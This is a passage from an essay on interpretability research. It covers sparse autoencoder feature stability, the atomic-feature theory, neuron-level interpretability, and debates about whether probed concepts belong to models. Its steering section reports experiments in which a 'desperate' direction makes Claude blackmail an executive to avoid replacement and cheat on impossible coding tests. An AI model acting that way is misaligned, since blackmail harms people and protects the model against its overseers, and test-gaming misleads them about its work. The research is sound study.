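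These experiments don't rule out a correct list, because SAEs may just be bad at finding it. The 30% agreement is also far more than chance would produce. Paulo and Belrose counted two directions as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 131,072 random ones would typically have a similarity of only about 0.08. Something therefore makes the two SAEs agree on tens of thousands of directions, but it could be the data rather than the network. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the same directions every time one runs it on the same data, and few people would call those the network's features.

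### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the single list. In their view SAEs disagree because most of them are too small or too sparse to hold all of it. The theory has one postulate, a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. There are M directions, called atoms, such that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of them with positive coefficients. The atoms must also be different enough that no combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out. In symbols, if A is the table of atoms, then

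‖A·v‖ ≥ γ·‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero and every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries. This guarantees that an activation determines its coefficients. If two different sets of K coefficients gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K atoms that cancelled out completely.

They derive a uniqueness theorem from this. Any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly, with the same number of directions (M) and the same maximum number of coefficients (K), must contain the same directions, though their order may differ. No exact dictionary can have a maximum below K, and one with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K coefficients. An AI system proved the final versions of the theorems, and the proofs are computer-checked.

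A small case shows why this is plausible. If a dictionary has three atoms in three dimensions and at most two are active at once, the activations lie on three planes, one for each pair of atoms. Any two of these planes meet in a line along the direction of the atom they share. Another dictionary with three directions, used at most two at a time, has to cover the same three planes, so its directions must lie along the same three lines. The dispute about (2.6, 0.8) couldn't be settled this way because both features could be active at once in a two-dimensional space, where there is only one plane and so no intersection to identify the features.

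The theorem also requires rich inputs. For every possible set of K atoms, there must be inputs that activate that set, in proportions so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. This rules out the useless dictionary that gives every input its own direction, which would otherwise be the sparsest, with one coefficient per input. But the condition is demanding, since with 1,000 atoms and ten active at a time there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. Strictly, no model that reads texts of limited length can meet it, because there are only finitely many such texts and finitely many lines can cover them. One can accept infinitely many inputs as an idealisation, but it is harder to justify requiring combinations that make no sense, such as an input about John Coltrane that has nothing to do with jazz.

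Peng and colleagues deal with Coltrane separately, and what they can recover in such cases is weaker. Let J be the direction for jazz and C the one for Coltrane, and suppose a text activates them with strengths 1 and 2. Then

1·J + 2·C = 3·J + 2·(C − J)

so a dictionary containing J and C − J works just as well, and its two features are active on exactly the same texts as before. The theory still determines when each feature is active, but no longer which way the Coltrane direction points. A person who steered a model with C − J instead of C would be turning down the jazz as well.

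Real SAEs are smaller than M and reconstruct activations imperfectly, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply to them directly. Peng and colleagues connect it to practice with what they call the recovery principle. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and T(m) the combined share of all the atoms too rare to be among the m commonest. An SAE with m directions, suitable sparsity and a nearly optimal fit will recover atom i whenever

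p_i ≥ C·T(m)

where C is here a constant that doesn't depend on m. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger SAEs recover more and more atoms, beginning with the commonest. The intuition comes from vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning might save effort by coining "sidewalktree", but would then need a clumsy phrase for a tree standing alone. A person allowed only a few hundred words would do better to keep "tree" and "sidewalk".

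Peng and colleagues tested the principle's three predictions using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions, trained on the embedding models gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

**Many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.** In SAEs of size 4,096, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in each of five larger SAEs, again counting a cosine similarity of 0.7 as a match. Comparing the texts on which features were active, instead of their directions, gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

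**SAEs trained on different texts should share the features common in both.** Across five training sets, including one built from Wikipedia and another that excluded it, pairs of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Pairs of PCA dictionaries shared at most 15%, and usually about 1%. This difference is the best evidence that the overlap between SAEs is more than a summary of the data, since the PCA dictionaries were built from the same data.

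**Large enough SAEs should contain both broad features and narrow ones.** If so, a broad feature that splits as the dictionary grows should come back when it grows further. Recovery on three hierarchies (first letters, places and biological species) was best in the two largest sizes. The letter *a* shows the return clearly. For words with four different beginnings, the table gives the share on which the Gemini SAE's general "starts with *a*" feature was active:

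| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip using "molecules", which are learned directions that mix several atoms. Suppose the atoms are pet, dog and cat. An SAE with only one direction for them learns something close to pet. With two, the best it can learn is pet + dog and pet + cat, so no feature is active for all pets. With three, it can learn all the atoms. This would explain absorption as well as splitting, and the Einstein direction would be another molecule.

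The atomic theory is the best current theory of a network's basic units, and it implies that the field's most famous feature, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, is probably not one of them either. Anthropic's researchers found that this feature's neighbours included directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco. According to the theory, these directions are similar because each contains an atom for the area, and they would become less similar if the SAE could use more coefficients at a time. In Peng and colleagues' SAEs, the median similarity between directions for *a*-prefixes fell from 0.144 at about 32,000 directions to 0.008 at 131,072.

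### What the atomic theory has yet to show

The results are good evidence against the claim that features change with every new dictionary, but they fall well short of establishing one complete set of features. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings, which represent a whole text as one vector and which search engines use to find similar texts. They have not yet tested the residual stream of a model that generates text, where most disputes about features arise. The 70% figure also covers fewer than 3,000 directions, about 2% of the number in the largest dictionary. The theory predicts this, since the most common atoms should be the stable ones. But Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure was for two dictionaries of the largest size, and these results don't show that the remaining 70% in their study would eventually become stable.

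The theory also predicts that features will recur, but not how many. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of features that the principle guarantees will recur grows only as the square root of the dictionary size m, so quadrupling the dictionary doubles that number. The observed overlap is much greater than the theorem guarantees.

The role of sparsity is more worrying, because the recovery principle assumes that the researcher has set the number of coefficients to K, the true number, which nobody knows. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 coefficients in their small SAEs and 128 in the largest two. When they allowed 128 in all of them, the dip in the table disappeared. This fits their account, in which splitting comes largely from allowing too few coefficients, and their simulations suggest that K need not be exactly right. But because K is unknown, a defender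 of the theory could blame a wrong K for a failed prediction. An independent way to estimate K would make the theory much easier to refute.

PCA is also a limited comparison, because it isn't designed to find sparse descriptions. A stricter control would be to apply the same SAEs to an untrained network, since SAEs can find interpretable-looking features even there.

### Making dictionaries agree

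In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) try to make SAEs stable without assuming that there are true features to find. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same directions and coefficients, ignoring order and sign.

They prove that stable directions are not enough to determine the coefficients. For some dictionaries, any SAE has an alternative that uses the same directions and reconstructs activations equally well but gives different coefficients on some inputs. They also prove that two SAEs will nearly agree if both have small errors, the directions that occur together are close to perpendicular, and the combinations of directions are varied enough. The disagreement goes to zero as the errors do.

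They then changed the standard SAE step by step and measured how far pairs of runs agreed about which directions were active. The figures below are the number active in both runs as a share of the number active in either:

| Version of the SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M, a small language model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 11% | 40% |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 49% | 63% |
| With a penalty for overlapping directions | 49% | 53% |
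| With a more powerful encoder as well | 99.7% | 38% |

The most elaborate version was almost perfectly stable on simple artificial data, which the researchers had built by adding together a few of 4,096 random directions at a time. On the language model Pythia, it was the least stable of the four, although it had the smallest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck before it reaches the best solution. They may be right, but it is also possible that Pythia's activations are not sums of a few directions.

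### Curved surfaces

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that many concepts lie along curved surfaces, or manifolds, in activation space, which straight directions can only cover piece by piece. Joshua Engels and colleagues had already found in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles.

Suppose a network represents the date as a point on a circle, and an SAE may use only one nonzero coefficient per date. With 12 evenly spaced directions, a date halfway between two of them is 15 degrees from each, which leaves an error of 26% of the activation's length. With 52 directions the largest error is 6%, and with 365 it is under 1%. A researcher would find features for months in the first dictionary, weeks in the second and days in the third. None of these sets is the true one, because the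 circle has no natural number of pieces, any more than the colour spectrum does (Russian has two basic words for what English calls blue).

If the sparse autoencoder can use two coefficients, and they can be negative, it can describe every date on the circle exactly with two perpendicular axes. Any other pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane would work equally well. So the network determines the plane and the circle in it, but not the directions of the axes.

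Goodfire trained SAEs on artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts and other shapes, and found three outcomes, depending on how many directions the SAE could use for each activation. The SAE gave every point its own feature ("shattering"), used a few shared features as coordinates ("compact capture"), or did something in between, with features that covered overlapping regions of various sizes ("dilution"). In real networks, the researchers observed dilution. For example, one surface represents temperature, with a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" active at one end and a feature for extreme heat active at the other. Each label is accurate, but a list of them doesn't show that temperatures form a scale. The researchers recovered several such surfaces from Llama 3.1 8B by grouping features that tend to be active in related ways.

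The curved account predicts that a larger dictionary can always divide a feature more finely, while the atomic theory predicts that atoms do not split. The return of the letter *a* supports atoms, but letters are discrete and temperature is continuous, so a network might well have both kinds of feature. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms whose strengths vary together can trace out a curved surface, and they show small sets of features doing so for dates and colours. This may be the same thing as Goodfire's compact capture. The two sides would still disagree about whether the individual directions are features in their own right, and interventions might help to decide. If a later layer responds to a position on the circle in the same way whichever pair of axes we use to describe it, the axes are coordinates and the circle is the better candidate for a feature.

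### The case for ordinary neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, also of Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the search for hidden directions had been unnecessary because the network's own neurons are its legible building blocks. The essay had unusual authority because he co-wrote *Zoom In*, which provided the best-known evidence for superposition. He now thinks he and his co-authors misread that evidence.

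That evidence was the car neuron whose information seemed to spread over dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car information from them, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. He says the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape that they share. He attributes the apparent chaos in InceptionV1's last layers to architectural problems and weak tools. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, rather than arbitrary mixtures.

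His preliminary estimates for language models come from Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can take positive or negative values, and he counts these two "poles" separately. About 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He attributes most of what still looks like polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's function branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

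If this is right, it solves much of the uniqueness problem, because identifying a network's neurons doesn't require choosing a dictionary size or a seed. The neuron axes are also not arbitrary, unlike the axes of the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide independent support for neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features.

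But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and warns that the 90% depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one considers a single job. The second choice is more troubling, because someone allowed to switch between kinds of relation could connect almost any two things. For example, "diy" is related to "do it yourself" by meaning and to "iy" by spelling.

The natural safeguard is to test what the descriptions predict. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A judge model that read only a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since "something about American geography" would do well for a neuron that detects Colorado. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's activity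 with values guessed from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised blocks also raised its loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues nevertheless accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Reactions were divided. According to the news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters objected that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used, and asked for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt.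 The request is reasonable because simple descriptions are most likely to work on ordinary text.

The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), came in late November and applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear description, a person would be unable to follow what they do together. However, the test keeps the most active neurons, and a method that chose them by their effect on the output might need far fewer. inneratom-ai promised a test of the 90% estimate but had not published one by the end of November.

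Cammarata's account and the atomic theory conflict less than they seem to. Cammarata is writing about the units inside MLP layers, where each number passes separately through a nonlinearity. Peng and colleagues tested the vectors that embedding models produce, whose single entries have no comparable reason to be meaningful. A network could compute with interpretable neurons and still represent more features in its residual stream than the stream has dimensions. It would then have one natural set of units for its computation and another for the information passed between layers.

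### Whether plurality counts against reality

Williams and colleagues would not be troubled by feature splitting, which looks like a defect only to people who assume that one level of detail must be correct. They think interpretability researchers have inherited the idea of a One True Decomposition from phrases like "carving neural networks at their joints" without arguing for it. Neuroscientists treat a neuron's firing as a single event for some purposes, and as the outcome of ion channels opening and closing for others. Williams and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that the best choice may vary with the purpose, a position philosophers call explanatory pluralism.

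Nelson and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. If two SAEs find different candidate mechanisms, they write, "they surely cannot both be correct". A sceptic can turn this into an argument against features in general:

1. If a network's features were real, competent methods would all find the same ones.
2. SAEs that differ only in their random seed find different ones.
3. So the features are not real.

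The first premise is false as it stands. Geographers can divide the United States into river basins or climate zones. The boundaries cross, and neither map is a more detailed version of the other, but both record facts about the country. Geographers can also divide the Mississippi basin into the basins of its tributaries without making the larger basin less real. The three base64 features are like those smaller basins, in that an SAE that has them is more detailed than one with a single base64 feature, and the two don't contradict each other.

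The comparison with biology helps less with SAEs trained from different random seeds. Biologists can explain how cells make up organs, but two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data, aren't related in that way, and nobody chose them for different purposes. A pluralist therefore has to explain why some features appear in only one of them. The other SAE may represent the same information as a combination of several directions, in which case the two dictionaries differ roughly as two sets of axes do, and neither is mistaken. It may also have missed the information altogether, or the feature may be an accident of training. Paulo and Belrose compared single directions, so their 30% figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

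Two decompositions sometimes conflict. For example, the two dictionaries for (2.6, 0.8) would conflict if deleting a feature had the expected effect in one but garbled the output in the other. The first would then describe that part of the computation better, regardless of what either researcher wanted to use it for. A pluralist can accept many good decompositions and still reject one that makes worse predictions.

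The existence of several different dictionaries for the same network therefore counts against there being one correct set of features, but it counts against features being real only if realism requires a complete dictionary. Whether features are real is better judged one feature at a time. The evidence that a feature belongs to the network is much stronger if it reappears in larger dictionaries, with new seeds and on different texts than if it appears in a single run, even if no dictionary containing it is the correct one.

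People who hope to make models safe by checking every feature don't need a unique list either, since any complete list would do, but they need to know which inputs each feature activates on. An SAE whose feature for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short" could just as easily have a deception feature that doesn't activate on one common kind of lie, because a separate direction with a harmless label has absorbed those cases.

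## Concepts: whether they belong to the model or to the investigator

A direction can appear in every dictionary and still not represent the concept it is labeled with. An investigator chooses the label, such as "cat" or "desperate", by reading the inputs that activate the direction, and that word may fit the investigator's categories better than the network's. Showing that the concept belongs to the model therefore requires evidence other than the label.

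### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that activations carry information about a property, but this is a very low bar. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) measures the information in bits, as the amount that knowing one thing helps in guessing another. If Z is a property of a sentence s, such as its grammatical structure, and h(s) is the activation that s produces, then

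I(Z; h(s)) ≤ I(Z; s)

because processing a sentence cannot add information about Z that the sentence lacked. If different sentences always produce different activations, the two sides are equal. The activations of an excellent language model then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the bare text does, and so would the activations of a network that merely scrambled the text reversibly. A probe therefore tells us something about the network only if the probe is too simple to have done the work itself, which is the same condition that kept Goedecke's brain from counting as an expert on German verbs.

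Even simple probes can mislead. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a constant record of how a character feels, even when the character hides it or talks about something else. They trained a linear probe on five kinds of dialogue. On four of them, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 71% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran the probe on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion. They suspected the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

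### Harding's criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property, for a system doing some task, if it meets three criteria:

1. Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to do the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

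Suppose a direction supposedly represents whether a film review is favourable. To apply the first criterion, a researcher trains a probe on some reviews and tests it on new ones. If the probe is right 90% of the time, but counting words like "superb" and "dreadful" is right 85% of the time, most of the probe's success can be achieved without a language model.

To test the second, the researcher deletes the component along this direction and has the model finish "Overall, I thought the film was". If the endings no longer match the reviews, but the grammar and the facts about the plot remain correct, the model was using the direction. If nothing changes, the model may not have been using it, or may have the same information elsewhere.

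For the third, the researcher looks for cases where the direction is wrong about a review and the model's output is wrong in the same way. For example, a reviewer writes "A triumph, if you enjoy watching paint dry", the direction gives a strongly favourable reading, and the model then recommends the film.

Philosophers disagree about whether the third criterion, misrepresentation, is necessary. Harding wants representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything alone, so misrepresentation doesn't belong among the tests for representation. It also objects that Harding's criteria are relative to a task, which is acceptable for engineering but not for a general account. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the misrepresentation criterion as redundant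 for its own purposes.

The criterion is useful because it requires the researcher to say what would count as a mistake, although the sarcastic review of the paint is hard to explain without knowing what the rest of the network does with the direction. If the direction stands for "this review is favourable", it misrepresented the review, but if it stands for "this review contains words of praise", it was correct, since "triumph" is one, and the mistake came later. The first two criteria could hold on either reading.

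### Cats and cat-shaped things

One family of theories explains representation by the information a state carries about what activates it, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that such theories explain why probes are relevant to representation. If representing the world is a matter of carrying information about it, nothing in particular stops a language model from doing so.

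If a state's content is simply the information it carries, it is hard to explain how the state could be wrong. Under the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that there is a cat only if there is one, so nothing could ever misrepresent. Looser definitions allow unreliable signals, but the content then tends to expand to include the apparent errors. A direction that is active for cats and for foxes at dusk could stand for "cat or fox at dusk", and would then never be wrong. Similarly, the SAE direction labelled "coffee" might stand for "coffee or coffins", in which case its activation on coffins would not be an error.

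Other philosophers define a representation's content by its effects. A frog will snap at a worm-shaped piece of cardboard. Anything small, long and moving activates the frog's detector, but snapping and swallowing help the frog only if the thing is food. On this theory, the detector therefore represents food and misrepresents the cardboard. In a network, an internal state's content would be whatever has to be true for the later computation to produce a suitable output.

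The two approaches can disagree about a network even when researchers know everything about it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into eight numbers. The network gave features 1 and 8 almost exactly opposite directions, so one axis represented both. An SAE trained on this network also learned a single direction for the pair, unit 78, but the SAE's coefficients cannot be negative. Unit 78 was active whenever feature 1 was present, but never in 500 samples containing feature 8. Yet when Bal forced its coefficient below zero, the network's output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average.

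Unit 78 stands for feature 1 alone if we judge it by its inputs, but for feature 1 or feature 8, depending on the sign, if we judge it by its effects. The axis in the toy network carries both features, while the SAE's coefficient, which belongs to the investigator's instrument, registers only feature 1. Someone who monitored the network with this SAE would never see feature 8 but could still increase it.

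In a harder case, Sofroniew and colleagues found a "desperate" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that is active when a user describes an eviction notice after 18 months without work. Boosting it makes the model cheat more on programming tasks, sometimes without any emotion in what it writes. The inputs suggest desperation, but the cheating alone would fit "willing to cut corners" just as well. The direction also raises the probability of words like "urgent" and "bankrupt", which favours the original label. Researchers can determine what a direction represents from its effects only if they look at a wide range of them.

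### Too few examples

Most methods for finding a concept start from examples of it. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that no set of examples can determine which concept the network has. Researchers reported that one image classifier had developed an airplane detector while learning to recognise airfields and hangars. But the detector may instead represent shiny tubes with horizontal bars. If all the planes in the pictures fit that description, the detector will respond to the same pictures either way.

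Automated labelling adds another problem, because the method behind the airplane claim compares each neuron with a fixed list of concepts and reports the best match. Räz connects this with van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection, which is that the best available hypothesis may still be false if the true one isn't on the list. Researchers can choose their own examples instead, but Freiesleben (2023) observes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the resulting "basketball" vector may be a vector for orange.

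Räz suggests looking for agreement between methods, such as a vector trained on examples and an image optimised to excite the same part of the network. These methods work differently, but a person also has to name what is in the optimised image, and someone who sees planes in the photographs will probably see a plane there too. Räz also suggests building artificial datasets with labels for parts and textures as well as whole objects. This seems more promising because it allows researchers to separate properties that normally occur together, for example by including a tube without wings.

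Sofroniew and colleagues used this sort of contrast. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking some Tylenol and asks for more. Changing the dose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg raised the reading on the "terrified" direction in later layers. The user's cheerful tone and almost all of the wording stayed the same, so the direction doesn't just detect frightening words.

Their tests also showed that these directions followed whichever emotion was relevant to the current stretch of text, whoever it belonged to, rather than recording how Claude itself was feeling. They worked much the same way for a user, for the assistant, and for characters called Person 1 and Person 2, while a separate set of directions represented the other speaker's emotions. "Claude's desperation" would therefore be a bad label for the "desperate" direction, even when it is active during Claude's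 own reasoning. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these results do not imply that the model has feelings.

### Stand-ins for concepts

Perhaps networks have only what Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, calls functional concept proxies. A proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept on one set of tasks, but fails to play them on some task outside that set. For example, an image classifier might sort photographs of pandas as accurately as people do, but label a panda a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to see.

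Boge's notion of a concept is fairly modest. It requires a stable but revisable representation that its owner can combine with others, as a dog might treat the same neighbour sometimes as a threat and sometimes as a hunting partner. He gives two reasons to doubt that networks have even these:

- People sometimes use concepts through conscious imagination, for example by picturing a triangle and changing its sides, and there is little evidence that networks are conscious.
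- People can keep connecting a concept to new ones, whereas developers typically train a network to minimise one fixed measure of error.

The second reason looks weaker for recent language models. Developers train them first to predict text and then to act as assistants, and a direction that Sofroniew and colleagues extracted from short stories also influenced programming. Boge himself expected that attributing concepts to networks would become easier to defend as the networks took in more kinds of input.

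The definition also applies to people. A first-year student's idea of epigenetics serves as well as a professor's in some conversations and fails in others, so it seems to be a proxy too. The distinction between a concept and a proxy may therefore be a matter of degree. Boge's definition still has a practical advantage, because it requires researchers to specify the tasks. For example, they can test the claim that a direction functions as the concept of deception in customer-service chats, and that claim implies nothing about military planning.

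Freiesleben proposes two tests that resemble Harding's first two criteria. Part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept applies and if removing it also removes the concept's contribution to the network's predictions. He applies these tests to the claim that single units in image classifiers represent human concepts. The 2017 study that introduced the method behind the airplane claim counted a match if a unit's active region and the labelled object shared just 4% of their combined area, and the best examples it showed reached only about 30%. One network had 37 "airplane" units. In a follow-up, deleting units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts, but that there is little evidence that they store them in single units.

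Boge thinks networks also learn concepts that people don't use, such as the texture typical of sweaters, and he is especially interested in these. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its audience's body language. An "Actually Smart Hans", by contrast, would have discovered something real that no human has a concept for. Nobody could collect examples of such a concept in advance, so any method that starts from human labels will miss it or describe it with the nearest familiar word.

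### The argument from manipulation

Researchers who think their concepts belong to the model usually rely on interventions. Their argument resembles Hacking's for the reality of electrons:

1. Researchers can turn a particular item in the network up or down.
2. When they do, behaviour changes in the way that the item's supposed content predicts.
3. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the network contained no such item, or if the item had some unrelated content.
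4. So the item is real and has roughly that content.

The most famous illustration is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned far up, which Anthropic let the public talk to for a day in May 2024. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. This was a striking demonstration of the second premise, but it was not a controlled experiment.

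Sofroniew and colleagues' study of emotions is much more careful. They listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, on 100 topics. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

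In the first experiment, they asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and used its choices to score each activity, much as chess ratings are computed from games. Activities that activated "blissful" tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's activation and the original scores strongly predicted how much adding its vector changed the scores (r = 0.85).

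The second experiment used a fictional company where an AI assistant learns that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The third used programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. One asks for a function that adds up a list of numbers impossibly fast, and the model can cheat by exploiting a regularity in the test data. The researchers added or subtracted vectors 5% as long as a typical activation:

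| | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" strongly subtracted and about 70% of the time with it strongly added. The blackmail results come from an earlier version of the model because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test.

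These effects are fairly specific. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, so adding an emotion, even a negative one, is not enough to increase it. But the second premise holds less well for some other vectors. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and adding "angry" increased it only up to a point, beyond which the model tended to tell the whole company about the affair. One can explain both results afterwards (a fearless assistant has fewer scruples, and a furious one plans badly), but one could have explained the opposite results too. The evidence from "desperate" and "calm" is better because the researchers had a hypothesis about the direction of each effect.

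### States the network never enters

A critic can object that steering shows how a network behaves when someone disrupts it, which may differ from how it normally works. Golden Gate Claude ran with a feature set far above any value that real text produces. Similarly, pressing on a person's eyeball makes them see light, but this doesn't show that the eye normally detects pressure.

The edits in the emotion study vary a good deal in size by this standard. The experiment on preferences added a vector half as long as the activation, which can turn the activation by up to 30 degrees. Adding a vector 5% as long turns it by less than 3 degrees, but this could still be a large change along the vector's direction. If activations had 4,096 entries and varied equally in all directions, the component along any one direction would typically be 1/64 of the activation's length, or 1.6%, so adding 5% would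 be about three times the typical amount. The effects could also build up, since the researchers repeated the edit throughout the scenario. The edit should be compared with the activation's component along the same direction on ordinary text, which may well be larger for an emotion than for a random direction.

The best reply comes from runs without steering. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each. The versions that produced more blackmail also had higher readings for "desperate" and lower ones for "calm", even before the model started to respond. Six prompts are not many, but together with the steering results they suggest that steering exaggerated something already happening in the model.

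### Waking a dormant pathway

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a subtler problem with patching that can arise even when the edit is small.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, though changing it would change the output. So neither entry explains how the network handles language.

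Now a researcher tests the diagonal direction (1, 1), by replacing the French activation's component along it with the English one. The French component is (0.5, 0.5) and the English one is (−0.5, −0.5), so the result is

(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1).

The second entry is now −1, a value it never takes naturally, and the output changes. The researcher has used information that the network ignores to trigger a mechanism that it never uses, but the result looks as though they have found the direction that carries language. An automated search for the direction with the largest effect could easily pick the diagonal.

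A researcher can catch this case by copying the entire English activation, which gives (−1, 0) and has no effect on the output. If patching a part does more than patching the whole, the researcher should be suspicious. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that Makelov, Lange and Nanda's definition of an illusion is too broad and would also count some good explanations as illusions. Networks spread information over several components, so a direction is not suspect merely because it can be split into parts that look odd separately. The example still shows that a successful patch on its own does not establish which pathway the network normally uses.

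### Recovered but inert

Bal's audit raises a different doubt, about how researchers decide that they have found a feature. In artificial settings, where the true directions are known, they usually test whether the SAE has learned a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the true one. Bal checked whether the matching SAE unit was ever active when the feature was present, and calls the unit causally inert if it was not.

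The toy network had kept 22 of its 32 features. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matching units (77%) were inert, compared with 2 of 22 (9%) in an excellent one. The 77% should be read cautiously, because only one of those 17 matches had passed the 0.9 test. When Bal retrained everything with a more reproducible procedure, 18 features passed in the poor SAE, and three of them (17%) were inert. The excellent SAE again had two inert units. These are more troubling because their directions were almost perfect, with similarities above 0.999. Both came from pairs of opposite features like 1 and 8, so a better SAE would not have helped.

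The results come from tiny networks, and the rates may not hold in larger ones. In a first test on GPT-2 with a looser threshold, Bal found matches for only seven of 83 concepts, and one of the seven was inert. One SAE direction was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, provide evidence on the other side. They studied sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that respond to a single word and its variants, so the right label was hardly in doubt. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, deleting such features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 layers. But the result depended on who had trained the SAE. With one family of SAEs, the word returned to nearly its old rank 96–98% of the time, apparently because other features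 could take over. So whether a model needs a certain feature may depend on which SAE the feature comes from.

### What steering does establish

A good steering experiment shows that moving the activation along a particular direction, by a particular amount and on particular inputs, changes the output in a particular way. Everyone, including an instrumentalist, can accept this causal claim. To claim that the model itself uses the direction, a researcher also needs consistent results without steering, as there were for "desperate", and preferably a deletion experiment. Showing that the direction has the right label takes further evidence. The best is a range of successful predictions on inputs and outputs unlike those that suggested the label, including cases where a rival label would lead to a different prediction.

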